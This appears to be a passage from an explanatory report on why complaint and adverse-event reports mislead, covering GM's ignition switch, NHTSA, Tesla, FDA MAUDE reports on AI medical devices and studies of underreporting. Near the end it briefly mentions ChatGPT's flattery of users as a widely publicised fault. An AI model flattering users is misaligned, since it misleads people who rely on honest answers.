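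GM hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall took so long. In *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* (2014), he told the Senate that keeping the part number concealed the change and led to "years of confusion among investigators", who were trying to explain why accident data differed so much between cars they believed had the same switch.

A March 2007 note at GM recorded that the engineer had increased the plunger force in April 2006. But the note was filed under an unrelated inquiry into the Ion, so an investigator who looked up the part number had no reason to open that file.

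The explanation came from a lawsuit, in which an investigator working for the family of a woman who had died in a Cobalt took two switches apart and compared them. In the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2016), the subcommittee's chairman said GM had not done this in more than seven years of inquiries. In April 2013, GM's investigator learned that a recently bought replacement switch differed from the original in a 2005 car. GM hired outside engineers to examine more switches, and on October 29 the supplier provided records confirming that the switch had been changed.

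The part number only partly explains the delay. By May 2012, GM's engineers knew that cars built before some point in 2006 had weak switches and that a weak switch could disable the airbags. GM could have recalled those cars without knowing why newer ones were better, but it waited until February 2014. It later admitted it had failed to tell NHTSA about the defect and agreed to forfeit $900 million. Earlier, its engineers had treated the stalls as an inconvenience because drivers could still steer. A GM manager had also kept the word "stall" out of the 2005 service bulletin to avoid NHTSA's attention, so dealers who searched for that word, the obvious one for a customer to use, would not have found the bulletin.

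The old number caused trouble even after GM understood the fault. GM had sold about 95,000 weak switches as spare parts, so a repair could have put one into a car that left the factory with a strong switch. General Motors' *GM Moves to Secure Recalled Ignition Switches* (2014) explains that the company could not practically trace them all. GM recalled another 824,000 US cars, from model years 2008 to 2011, to make sure none had a weak switch.

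### What NHTSA missed

One outsider, state trooper Keith Young, worked out the connection between the ignition and the airbags in a few months. In October 2006, two teenagers died when a Cobalt crashed in Wisconsin. Young found the ignition in "accessory" and saw that the airbags had not inflated. He searched NHTSA's website and found five complaints about Cobalts that had switched off while moving, three of which mentioned a leg or knee touching the ignition or key chain. He also found GM's service bulletin. His February 2007 report concluded that the key had probably turned and disabled the airbags.

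Five complaints were enough for Young because they described how the fault happened and he had a wrecked car to compare them with. GM had an electronic copy of his report in 2007, but none of the engineers investigating the switch recalled seeing it before 2014. Two NHTSA employees also reviewed the report in 2007, but neither noted the link between the switch and the airbags.

Between January 2003 and February 2014, NHTSA received 9,266 complaints about the recalled models, on all kinds of problems. The Office of Inspector General found several reasons why the relevant ones did not stand out.

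NHTSA received nearly 78,000 complaints in 2014, or about 330 each working day. The employee who read them first spent roughly half of each day on other duties, which would leave about 45 seconds per complaint in an eight-hour day. About 90% of complaints went no further. The eight specialists who received the rest could search all complaints for similar cases, but four did not do so consistently. This made it easy to dismiss a complaint that was weak evidence alone but would have been stronger alongside 20 similar ones.

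The categories made similar cases hard to find. Manufacturers sorted their early warning reports into 24 categories, but an average vehicle has more than 15,000 components. GM filed one report of a knee switching off a Cobalt under engines and a very similar report about another model under electrical problems. It filed Young's crash under no listed component. NHTSA's contractors also misfiled complaints. When a driver reported in 2003 that an Ion had switched off three times after a knee hit the keys, they entered the complaint partly under headlight switches. Owners choose from a list of 18 parts, and the employee who read the complaints estimated that 50% to 75% named the wrong one.

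NHTSA's statistical tests were also hard to interpret because the agency had not established what results to expect if there were no defects. A test that compares 100 models in 24 categories and wrongly raises an alarm in 1% of comparisons will produce about 24 false alarms even if every car is sound. An analyst who does not know this cannot tell whether 30 alarms are a cause for concern. Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts of user complaints also lack such a baseline.

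NHTSA sometimes grouped cars that it needed to separate. In 2011, it compared 22 vehicles with possible airbag problems, and the 2005 to 2010 Cobalt ranked second for incidents with injuries and fourth for those with deaths. The Cobalt entry combined cars with weak switches and cars with strong ones. The newer cars had few failures, so they lowered the average and made the older ones look safer than they were. NHTSA could have separated them by model year, but it had no record of a change that would give it a reason to.

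A 2023 audit by the same office found that NHTSA had reorganized its defects work and was modernizing its data systems, but still often missed its own deadlines for finishing investigations.

### When the part is software

A manufacturer can now change how a car drives by sending it new software, without altering any of its parts. NHTSA receives complaints from owners, and since 2021 it has also required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver-assistance systems.

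Both kinds of report contributed to an investigation that NHTSA opened in October 2025 into about 2.9 million cars with Tesla's Full Self-Driving, software that steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises. NHTSA's opening summary counted 58 reports of traffic violations, such as running red lights or entering lanes meant for oncoming traffic, from owners' complaints, mandatory crash reports and news stories. Several cars had run a red light at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests that the software had difficulty with that intersection. Tesla then took steps to correct the problem there.

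The public records can't be used to sort these incidents by software version. The mandatory crash form has a field for the version, but companies can ask NHTSA to keep it confidential, and for Tesla's crashes the version is redacted in the published data. Owners' complaints include the vehicle identification number, but that stays the same when the software changes. NHTSA can ask Tesla for the version, but an outside analyst who counts red-light violations cannot tell whether one release caused most of them or whether a later one fixed the problem.

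Customers of other AI products are in a similar position. Suppose the company that makes the note-taker used at North and South corrects how it handles drug doses in March but leaves the version label unchanged. South gets the correction immediately and North gets it in June. For three months, North's doctors report more wrong doses than South's, although both hospitals appear to run the same version. A manager who trusts the label will look for the cause in North's patients, staff or microphones, much as GM's investigators looked at the anti-theft system.

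The date of each report would help, as the date of manufacture helped at GM. But unlike a car's date of manufacture, a hospital's software can change many times and return to an earlier version, so the manager would need to know what was running at each hospital on the day of each error.

In 2012, GM's investigators could still go to a salvage yard, find switches made years earlier and measure them. The manager may not be able to do the same with an AI model, because once a company replaces a model on its servers, customers usually cannot run the old one. Only the company can then repeat the comparison, and only if it has kept a copy.

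## What do medical device reports record about AI devices, and what do they leave out?

GM's investigators could sort drivers' reports by model year and see that newer cars behaved differently, but analysts can rarely do anything similar with reports about medical AI. In MAUDE, the FDA's device database, reports on AI devices almost never include where the device was used, and about a third lack the date of the event. The reporting rules are also meant for injuries and breakdowns that someone can recognize in a single patient, and an AI device that works worse at one hospital than at another may not cause any.

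### Who reports, and what

Most reports come from companies. According to FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, a manufacturer must report when it learns that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a *malfunction*, a failure of the device to perform as intended, if a recurrence would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury. Importers and health care facilities have narrower duties:

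| Who must report | Deaths | Serious injuries | Malfunctions | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | To the FDA | To the FDA | To the FDA | 30 days, or 5 working days for urgent dangers |
| Importer | To the FDA and the manufacturer | To the FDA and the manufacturer | To the manufacturer | 30 days |
| Hospital or similar facility | To the FDA and the manufacturer | To the manufacturer, or to the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | Not required | 10 working days |

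Patients, doctors and nurses may report voluntarily, but few do. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016) studied 10,624 MAUDE reports on surgical robots and found that manufacturers and distributors had sent about 98% of them.

A hospital whose AI tool makes errors without seriously hurting anyone therefore has no duty to tell the FDA. If the hospital complains to the manufacturer, the company must keep the complaint on file and decide whether it must be reported. Complaints that don't have to be reported, including many about ordinary performance, stay with the company. Since 2018, some manufacturers have been able to send quarterly summaries, so one report can cover several events.

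A MAUDE record names the device and its manufacturer, classifies the event as a death, injury, malfunction or other, and has fields for the dates of the event and the report. It also has a short description of what happened and any comments from the manufacturer. Boldrick and Fitzgerald (2026), in *A Medical Device Manufacturer’s First Introduction*, list the searchable fields, including brand name, model number and device identifier, but warn that these fields are sometimes empty.

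### What 943 reports contain

Reports on medical software were rare for most of the past decade. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* (Ceross and Bergmann, 2021) found 215 reports on standalone software among the 5.1 million that MAUDE received from 2015 to 2019. The count excludes software built into other devices.

In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) linked 823 AI devices that the FDA had cleared between 2010 and 2023 to 943 reports from the same years, an average of little more than one report per device. A bioMérieux machine that identifies microbes in patients' samples (319 reports) and DarioHealth's blood glucose meter (275 reports) together accounted for 63% of the total.

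Reports on AI devices are clearly concentrated in a few products, but it is uncertain whether they are more concentrated than reports on other devices. Babic and colleagues write that fewer than five devices produced over 98% of the reports on AI devices, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. Their table doesn't support the 98% figure, because the four largest of its 20 product types contain only 776 of the 943 reports, or 82%.

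The two products at the top of the list are not necessarily worse than the rest. Their manufacturers may report more diligently, as Babic and colleagues point out, and the data do not include how often people used each device. A product with few reports can also have a dangerous fault. The WAVE Clinical Platform, which lets hospital staff watch patients' vital signs remotely, had only two reports, but in both, an emergency alert failed to reach its intended recipients.

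The event categories are unreliable too. Manufacturers classified 857 of the 943 events as malfunctions, 84 as injuries and two as deaths. Both people who died had used the Dario meter. Their spouses had called the company, and neither account links the death to the meter. In one injury report, a HeartFlow heart analysis had wrongly cleared a patient who later needed urgent care. HeartFlow traced the error to a human analyst, not to its software. Someone who only counted categories would blame AI devices for all three events.

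Many fields were empty, more often for AI devices than for medical devices in general:

| Missing information | Reports on AI devices | Reports on devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Event location | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Event date | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

Babic and colleagues count 610 of 943 reports for health professionals, which is 65%, not 73%, but still well above 43%. The differences may be due less to AI than to the Dario meter, which people use at home and which accounts for 29% of the reports. Some of its users never answered when DarioHealth asked for more information.

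### Why the reports cannot separate two hospitals

Suppose two hospitals, North and South, use the same AI tool to look for bleeding on brain scans, and MAUDE contains 70 reports about it. If 60 came from North and 10 from South, someone should investigate, whereas 35 from each would show no sign of a difference. An analyst can't tell these cases apart if the reports omit the location. Even a completed location field might not help, since a setting such as "hospital" does not identify which hospital.

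Missing error dates and reporter occupations make the comparison harder still. If South installed a new version in March, an analyst would need the dates of the errors to see whether they began then. The date of the report is a poor substitute, because the manufacturer may learn of an error late and then has 30 days to report it. The reporter's occupation matters because a radiologist and a patient notice different errors.

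The FDA receives reports from known places through MedSun, which its August 2026 newsletter describes as a network of more than 300 clinical facilities that report through a secure website. If several of them used the same AI tool, the FDA could compare their reports, though it would still need to know how much each facility used the tool.

A *unique device identifier*, a code that manufacturers must put on most devices, solves part of the problem. Under federal labeling rules, a fixed part of the code identifies the manufacturer and model, and a variable part can give details such as a lot or serial number. For standalone software that customers download, the variable part must include the version number. A report with the complete code could therefore link a fault to a specific software version, which was impossible with GM's unchanged part number.

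But the code identifies a product rather than a particular deployment of it. The FDA's public database of identifiers contains each device's description, manufacturer, product type, risk class and date of entry, according to Ceross and Bergmann. An analyst could not use it to find out which version North was running on a given day. A version number also does not cover local differences, such as the scanner that supplies the images or the score at which the tool raises an alarm.

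Some devices may also depend on a general-purpose model that another company supplies and updates, so the manufacturer may not know that its product has changed. In August 2026, the FDA asked for advice on how manufacturers should detect such updates, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

Reports also usually leave out exposure, meaning how much a device is used. When the FDA approved a product called SimpleScreen CRC, it required the manufacturer to state each year how many units of each model it had sold, so that the agency could judge how common adverse events were. The product had gone through premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding route to market. Only two of the 882 AI devices the FDA had listed by the time of Babic and colleagues' study had taken that route. Even national sales figures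 would not show how often North and South used the device.

### When poor performance is not a malfunction

Even complete reports would miss some faults, because nobody can see them in a single case. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that estimates a patient's chance of having a disease at 80%. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the device has not necessarily malfunctioned, because its estimate left a 20% chance of that. A fault in the estimates shows only across many patients, for example if the device gives the same 80% to 100 patients and only 30 have the disease.

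The same arithmetic can hide a difference between hospitals. Suppose the device estimates an 80% chance of disease for each of 100 patients at North and 100 at South, and 80 of the North patients have the disease but only 30 of the South patients do. The estimate is accurate at North and far too high at South. But a doctor at South who sees one of the 70 healthy patients has no malfunction to report, because the case looks just like those of the 20 healthy patients at North. Only someone who collects scores and diagnoses from both hospitals can find the difference.

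Differences like this can arise without a software error. A device may perform worse when its new patients differ from those in its training data, a problem known as *covariate shift*. Babic and colleagues imagine a glucose monitor that a company trains on obese younger men and then sells to older men who are not obese. In *concept drift*, the relationship between patients' characteristics and their health changes. This could happen if a hospital took a tool tested on its general patients and used it to manage intensive care admissions. MAUDE has no category for either problem because neither is a single event that happens to one patient.

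Doctors may also deal with a poor tool by ignoring it. If a triage program gives unhelpful advice, they can go back to working without it, and neither they nor the manufacturer has a reason to file a report.

The FDA made a similar argument in April 2026, when it rejected a petition to exempt some radiology AI from review before sale and have manufacturers monitor their products after sale instead. The petition stated that radiologists readily notice changes that affect the software's safety. According to Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the FDA replied that a patient's correct diagnosis may not be known before the software's output leads to a misdiagnosis. After a screening mammogram, for instance, a doctor may need a biopsy to find out whether the software's warning was right.

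The petition also pointed to how few adverse events such devices had caused. According to a newsletter item in *Breaking News* (2026), the FDA answered that performance failures such as false positives are not documented as adverse events. A device can therefore have few reports in MAUDE and still make many errors.

### Reports on the TruDi system before and after AI

Even a sharp rise in reports can be hard to interpret. The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. In 2021, its seller Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to the software. In February 2026, Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* compared reports from before and after the change.

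In the roughly three years before Acclarent added AI to its surgical navigation system, the FDA received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. It has since received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. These describe at least 10 people injured between late 2021 and November 2025, and most of the injuries allegedly happened after the system showed surgeons the wrong position for their instruments. Two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery and sued, alleging that the AI had contributed. Acclarent denies their allegations.

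Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong. The company also said that no credible evidence links the alleged injuries to the system or its AI.

Reports per year rose about ninefold, from fewer than three to about 25. But if surgeons used TruDi three times as often and companies reported three times the share of its problems, the yearly count would rise ninefold without any change in safety. Reuters doesn't give the number of operations.

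Growth of this kind has happened with surgical robots. Alemzadeh and colleagues found that yearly MAUDE reports on them rose about 32-fold between 2006 and 2013, while the number of operations rose tenfold. From 2007, the rate of injuries and deaths stayed roughly constant, at about 83 per 100,000 operations. Reports of broken instruments increased suddenly after mid-2012, and Alemzadeh and colleagues suggest this was due to a change in the manufacturer's reporting practices and to publicity in early 2013 about the safety of robotic surgery. The TruDi lawsuits could have prompted reports in the same way, and so could a recall that began in September 2023 (FDA, *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System*, 2023).

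Reporting habits are a less convincing explanation for the injuries, because a surgeon is unlikely to overlook a stroke and manufacturers must report serious injuries. But one injury before the change is too few for a reliable baseline, and the injury count also depends on the number of operations. The reports also don't show which part of the system failed. The AI identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates a path between two points that the surgeon chooses, so an error in an instrument's position could have come from something other than the AI.

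The TruDi reports are therefore a good reason to investigate but weak evidence that AI caused the harm. Investigators would learn more by comparing operations that used the old software with similar ones that used the new software over the same months. They would need to know the software version and the number of operations at each hospital.

Reports on other AI devices also leave the cause of problems unclear. Reuters counted at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 on products on the FDA's list of AI devices. At least 115 of them (8%) mentioned software, algorithms or programming. Reports attributing a failure to the AI may also be wrong. At least 16 reports alleged that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognize abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed them and concluded that its device had missed only one. It attributed some of the others to problems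 with displaying data but declined to explain each case fully, so outsiders cannot check its conclusion.

### What the FDA has changed

Since 2025, the FDA has begun to change how it publishes reports, but it has mostly asked for advice on monitoring AI devices. On March 11, 2026, it launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which combines its separate databases for drugs, vaccines, devices and other products. It planned to replace MAUDE by the end of May and publish reports in real time, according to RAPS's *FDA consolidates adverse events reporting systems*. The move may have taken longer, because *Capitol Forum Analysis of June MAUDE Data*, from mid-July 2026, still describes MAUDE as updated monthly.

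Faster publication would help analysts notice a cluster of reports sooner but would not fill in a missing hospital or version. The FDA also warns that AEMS contains duplicate, incomplete and unverified reports and that, like MAUDE, it cannot show how often a problem occurs.

In autumn 2025, the FDA asked for comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use and detect changes over time (Law, 2025, *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring*). In August 2026, it followed up with a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. According to Arnold & Porter, the possibilities raised in the paper include repeating a device's tests at intervals, having clinicians review samples of its output and watching for declining performance. All three could reveal errors that nobody had reported.

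In the discussion paper, the FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for stronger monitoring afterward. The petition it rejected in April went further and would have removed the review before sale, leaving the FDA no way to evaluate each manufacturer's monitoring plan. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes the document as neither draft guidance nor a proposal to change policy. It also concerns future products, since no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way as of September 2026, according to MedTech Dive.

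Closer monitoring would need expert staff, and the FDA has lost some. Reuters reported that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one of the FDA's main technical units were laid off or chose to leave in 2025. A spokesperson for the agency's parent department told Reuters that the FDA was still recruiting people with AI expertise.

Outsiders get even less information in some other countries. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* (Kale, Dattani and colleagues, 2024) found that the UK regulator publishes manufacturers' notices of corrective action, but not the reports behind them. Australia publishes reports, but its database has no search term for AI, so researchers have to search for "software" and sort the results by hand. Kale and colleagues knew of no reporting process designed specifically for medical AI.

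### Better reports or a different kind of monitoring

One of two remedies Babic and colleagues propose is to keep the reporting system and make it more informative. Manufacturers would tell the FDA each quarter if they had significantly updated a device's training data or the conditions of its use had changed substantially. They would also measure the device's performance in different patient groups and check that similar patients get similar results. The FDA would do more to catch missing or wrong information, and independent investigators would examine deaths and serious injuries before anyone filed a report.

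This is the easier reform, because manufacturers already send reports and the FDA already has a system to receive them. Dated notices of changes would give investigators the kind of record GM's investigators lacked. Individual reports can also reveal failures that nobody thought to test for, such as WAVE's missing alerts. But the quarterly updates would cover only what the manufacturer knows, and Babic and colleagues acknowledge that a device's patient population can change without the manufacturer noticing.

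The other remedy is to rely less on reports of individual events. Each device would have a label, like the nutrition label on food, describing the patients the manufacturer trained and tested it on. A hospital in California could then see that a company had tested a device only on white men aged 35 to 49 in New York, and check it before relying on it for young Black women. The label could also explain how to read the device's output, which might prevent some of the human errors that now appear in MAUDE as malfunctions.

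A label cannot show that performance has declined since the device went on sale. Babic and colleagues therefore propose combining labels with continuous reporting in which manufacturers, hospitals and regulators treat the device as one part of a larger system of care, though they leave the details open. The case for this approach is strongest for errors that look unremarkable one at a time, like South's 70 false alarms, because regular checks can include patients whose cases drew no complaints. But someone has to establish the correct diagnosis for those patients, which can be slow and expensive.

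The value of either remedy would depend largely on how manufacturers break down their results. Babic and colleagues ask for results by patient group but not by hospital. Suppose a device is right 95% of the time at nine hospitals and 75% of the time at a tenth, and all ten use it equally often. The manufacturer could truthfully report 93% accuracy, but that figure would not show that one hospital had five times the error rate of the others.

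## How much goes unreported, and when does that distort a comparison?

In 1984, fewer than 1% of the device problems that US hospital staff described in a national survey had reached the FDA. Losing that many reports makes problems harder to notice, but it doesn't necessarily distort a comparison between two hospitals. The comparison becomes misleading when one hospital reports a larger share of its problems than the other. Studies in several fields have found large differences in the share reported.

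### How much goes missing

The 1984 figure comes from the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal programs for Congress. Chelimsky (1987) explained the method to a House subcommittee in *Medical Devices*. GAO asked a representative sample of hospitals about problems with ten kinds of device, including infusion pumps and anesthesia machines. It then traced each problem from one organization to the next until the report reached the FDA or went no further.

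GAO estimated that hospitals would have described 1,175 significant problems if each had been asked for one. Hospitals told an outside organization about 593 of these, about half. Manufacturers had only 12% in their central files. Many reports had gone no further than a regional office, and 83% of the hospitals' reports were oral.

The 1% figure doesn't apply to all devices or to the present, because experts had picked the ten devices expecting problems with them, and manufacturers had no general duty to report until December 1984. But GAO's *Medical Devices* (1986), the full report on the study, predicted that the new duty would improve reporting only slightly, because manufacturers cannot pass on problems that hospitals never report to them.

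Most harmful drug reactions also go unreported. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), a review by Hazell and Shakir, covers 37 studies from 12 countries. In each study, researchers searched intensively for reactions and counted how many were missing from the official reporting system. The median share missing was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%.

More recent figures cover harm to hospital patients on Medicare, the US insurance program mainly for older people. In *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) estimated that hospitals' incident reporting systems captured 14% of such harm. For a study published in July 2025, the office identified harm among 770 patients discharged in October 2018 and asked their hospitals whether they had recorded it. Of 266 events,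 hospitals had missed 49% and captured 35%, and the office could not classify the other 16%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*.

The rise from 14% to 35% doesn't show that staff report more than they used to, because the newer study also counted harm that hospitals found by other means, most often by reviewing medical records or monitoring patients in real time.

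### One comment per hundred notes

In the San Francisco study of an AI note-taker, discussed earlier in connection with medication errors, most doctors never commented on the drafts. Doctors could choose whether to use the note-taker, made by Abridge, and could comment on any draft from inside the app. Dai and colleagues collected the comments from June 2024 to October 2025. In that time, 470 doctors used the note-taker for 50,123 consultations and commented on 467 of them, or 0.93%. All the comments came from 55 doctors.

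The researchers used software to group comments with similar meanings. They removed 77 that had little to do with safety, such as praise for spelling "restless legs syndrome" correctly, and grouped the remaining 390 again:

| Group | Comments | Share | Typical complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medication | 72 | 18.5% | Misspelled drug names, wrong doses or plans |
| Sleep medicine | 67 | 17.2% | Missing symptoms, missing phone number of the sleep center |
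| Wording and names | 61 | 15.6% | Misspelled names, awkward references to the patient |
| Discussions | 59 | 15.1% | Omitted talk about surgery, diagnoses or examination findings |
| Mistaken identity | 37 | 9.5% | Statements credited to the wrong person, wrong past diagnoses |
| Formatting | 34 | 8.7% | Disorganized notes, text in the wrong section |
| Assessment and plan | 32 | 8.2% | Missing or misplaced information |
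| History and plan | 28 | 7.2% | Missing diagnoses, issues that nobody had discussed |

The sleep medicine group came largely from the one specialist mentioned earlier. The comments show that this specialist encountered these problems, but not that sleep consultations go wrong more often than others. A heart specialist who received equally poor drafts but never commented would not appear in the table.

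The researchers tried to correct for frequent commenters by keeping at most ten comments per doctor. The cap affected only five doctors but cut the total from 390 comments to 101. If both counts come from the same data, those five had written about 340 of the 390. A sleep group of 13 comments remained. Since no doctor could contribute more than ten, at least one doctor besides the specialist must have written a comment that the software placed there. The cap reduced the specialist's influence but could not show whether sleep medicine was a real weakness.

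The study is also limited to one hospital system, and the researchers did not check what doctors wrote against recordings of the consultations. Some of the groups labeled as safety problems, such as formatting, may rarely endanger anyone. The comments can't be used to calculate an error rate, because doctors can correct a draft without mentioning it. As a rough estimate, if the San Francisco drafts had errors as often as the notes that Fox and colleagues checked (24.8%, excluding invented names and dates), about 12,400 drafts would have contained an error, and the 390 comments would cover roughly 3% of them.

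### Equal and unequal underreporting

A reporting rate of 3% would still allow a fair comparison if it were 3% everywhere. When two hospitals are compared by reports per note,

ratio of reports = ratio of problem rates × ratio of reporting rates

If the reporting rates are equal, their ratio is 1 and the reports give the right answer on average. Suppose North and South each write 20,000 notes, and the note-taker gets 200 doses wrong at North and 400 at South:

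| Reporting rate at North | Reporting rate at South | Reports from North | Reports from South | How South looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 200 | 400 | Twice as bad |
| 10% | 10% | 20 | 40 | Twice as bad |
| 1% | 1% | 2 | 4 | Twice as bad |
| 20% | 10% | 40 | 40 | The same |
| 40% | 10% | 80 | 40 | Half as bad |

When two hospitals underreport at the same rate, an analyst has fewer reports to compare, which makes it harder to rule out chance. A split of 2 to 4 reports could easily be chance, while a split of 20 to 40 probably isn't. With a reporting rate of 1%, the analyst would have to wait ten times as long as with 10% to collect the same number of reports, but would not be misled about which hospital was worse.

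Unequal underreporting hides the difference in the fourth row and reverses it in the fifth. Waiting for more reports only makes the wrong answer look more certain.

Mistaken complaints can distort the comparison even when doctors at both hospitals report the same share of errors. If they report 10% of wrong doses and also complain about one in every thousand correct notes, North sends about 40 reports and South about 60. South then looks 1.5 times as bad as North, when it is actually twice as bad.

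Small differences in the share of problems that go unreported can conceal large relative differences in reporting rates. Hazell and Shakir's review gives a range of 82% to 98% unreported, which means reporting rates of 18% to 2%. If two hospitals had the same number of problems but reported at those two rates, one would file nine times as many reports as the other. The review combines different countries, drugs and methods, so the reporting rates of two sites within one system may well be closer.

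Reporting rates also vary a lot within a single system. Research summarized in *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) found that Hong Kong police recorded 57.5% to 59.9% of crashes that required hospital care, but only about a third of those involving children or cyclists. *Comparison of hospital episodes with ‘drug‐induced’ disorders* (Barrow, Waller and Wise, 2006) compared British reports of 20 types of drug reaction with hospital admissions and found that the ratio of reports to admissions ranged from 0% to 130%. A ratio above 100% suggests that the hospital records were incomplete too.

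In the 2025 study of patient harm, teaching hospitals missed 62% of events and other hospitals missed 46%. If hospitals recorded all the rest, a teaching hospital would record 38 of every 100 events and another hospital would record 54. The teaching hospital would then look about 30% safer even if both had the same rate of harm.

### Why some people report more than others

Some users don't recognize a problem or don't know where to report it. More than half the hospital staff in GAO's survey didn't know they could report device problems to the FDA. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) updated an earlier review that had found a strong link between underreporting and health workers' knowledge and attitudes. A hospital that trains its doctors to check and report AI errors may therefore appear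 to have a worse AI system than a hospital that doesn't.

Hospitals also disagree about what to report. In the 2025 study, staff did not consider 46% of the missed events to be harm, often because the events were known complications. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* adds that some hospitals required staff to report only events that led to serious injury or death.

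People report more when they expect something in return. In GAO's survey, hospitals reported problems almost twice as often when a warranty, service contract or exchange agreement covered the device. A hospital with a responsive AI supplier could send more complaints than one whose earlier complaints went unanswered. Trust in the recipient may matter for the same reason, and a heavy workload discourages reporting. A busy doctor may also check drafts less carefully and miss errors that a colleague with more time would find.

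Users who can easily fix an error have less reason to report it. A doctor who sees "500 mg" in a draft where the dose should be "1 g" can correct it in seconds, but reporting it takes longer. So drafts that need a complete rewrite may produce more complaints than drafts with small, dangerous errors.

Fear of blame could also suppress reports, especially about the worst outcomes. Hospitals in GAO's survey were less likely to report a problem to anyone outside the hospital if it had injured a patient, and they did not report the one problem associated with a death. They were more likely to report faults they blamed on the manufacturer than mistakes by their own staff. GAO did not establish that fear caused this pattern, but fear of blame could still affect reports about note-takers, because a doctor who reports a wrong dose in a note they already signed also admits to having missed it.

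Analysts cannot assume that people report serious problems reliably. In Hazell and Shakir's review, five studies of general practice found that a median of 80% of serious reactions went unreported, compared with 95% of all reactions. In five hospital studies, 95% of even the serious reactions went unreported. The 2025 study found that hospitals captured severe harm no more often than temporary harm.

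If hospitals report different but stable shares of their errors, comparing each hospital with its own past still works. Suppose North always reports 30% of wrong doses and South always reports 5%. If an update doubles South's wrong doses, South's reports will double too, while North's stay level. This comparison fails when something, such as publicity, changes the share a hospital reports.

### The Toyota complaints of 2009 and 2010

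In August 2009, a Lexus made by Toyota sped out of control near San Diego and crashed, killing four people. A floor mat had trapped the accelerator pedal. Toyota announced a recall over floor mats in October and another over sticking pedals in January 2010. Congress held hearings early that year.

NHTSA's *Technical Assessment of Toyota Electronic Throttle Control (ETC) Systems* (2011) examined about 3,000 complaints, made since 2000, of *unintended acceleration* in Toyotas, in which a car speeds up without the driver meaning it to. Owners sent 71% of these complaints after the October 2009 recall announcement, and 43% in February and March 2010 alone.

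The surge does not mean that Toyotas had suddenly become more dangerous, because many of the complaints described old incidents. Over the decade, owners filed 64% of all complaints within a month of the incident. In early 2010, only 42% of acceleration complaints were filed that soon, and 26% described incidents more than a year old. In the almost ten years before the October recall, NHTSA received 11 complaints about fatal crashes that might have involved unintended acceleration in Toyotas. It received 39 more in the next five months, half of them about incidents more than two years old.

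Complaints about other faults and other manufacturers rose too. NHTSA received more than 38,000 complaints of all kinds in 2009 and more than 65,000 in 2010. It concluded that publicity was the main reason for the timing and volume of the acceleration complaints. This is *stimulated reporting*, in which the number of reports rises because more people decide to report.

Publicity affected Toyota more than its competitors, so it could also distort a comparison between brands. To remove the effect, an analyst would have to exclude all complaints that NHTSA received after the San Diego crash, whatever the date of the incident. Excluding only incidents that happened after the crash would not be enough, because many owners reported old incidents late.

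Some of the complaints in the surge came from mechanical defects, and Toyota recalled more than seven million vehicles for trapped and sticking pedals. But NASA engineers found no electronic fault that could explain the large, sudden accelerations, and NHTSA attributed most low-speed incidents to drivers pressing the wrong pedal. The number of complaints could not show how many came from defects and how many from driver error.

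A few specific complaints had been more useful in 2007. According to the National Academies' *Review of National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Initiatives on Unintended Acceleration*, NHTSA opened an investigation after finding five complaints from drivers of recent Camry and Lexus cars. The acceleration had started at high speed and continued, unlike the short bursts in most earlier complaints. This suggested a stuck pedal, and investigators found loose rubber floor mats in the cars.

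The same effect can occur with AI products, since one widely shared post can prompt thousands of users to describe similar experiences. Some faults also get more publicity than others. Dai and colleagues note that ChatGPT's flattery was easy to turn into a funny or alarming post and appeared to affect everyone. A fault that causes errors in one hospital's dosing instructions is harder to turn into such a post and appears to affect fewer people.

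### Estimating the reporting rate

A count of reports normally cannot show what share of problems people report. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, used duplicate reports to get around this limit. When a tree falls in a New York street, several residents may report it. Once the first report establishes that the tree has fallen, later ones show how readily people nearby report it.

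Liu and colleagues estimate the reporting rate by dividing the number of reports after the first by how long the problem then stayed open to reporting, usually until an inspector came. If 100 fallen trees receive 50 more reports over a combined 1,000 days after their first, the rate is 0.05 reports per tree per day, so a newly fallen tree would wait an average of 20 days for its first report. The calculation leaves out first reports because a tree enters the data only if it has one, so counting them would make the estimated rate too high.

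The method, applied to 223,416 requests to the city's parks department, gave an average delay of 2.2 days for a typical hazardous tree in Manhattan and 4.3 days for a similar one in Queens. Counting duplicates would have suggested the opposite, because Manhattan had 1.12 reports per incident and Queens had 1.31. Inspectors reached Manhattan's trees sooner, which left less time for duplicate reports.

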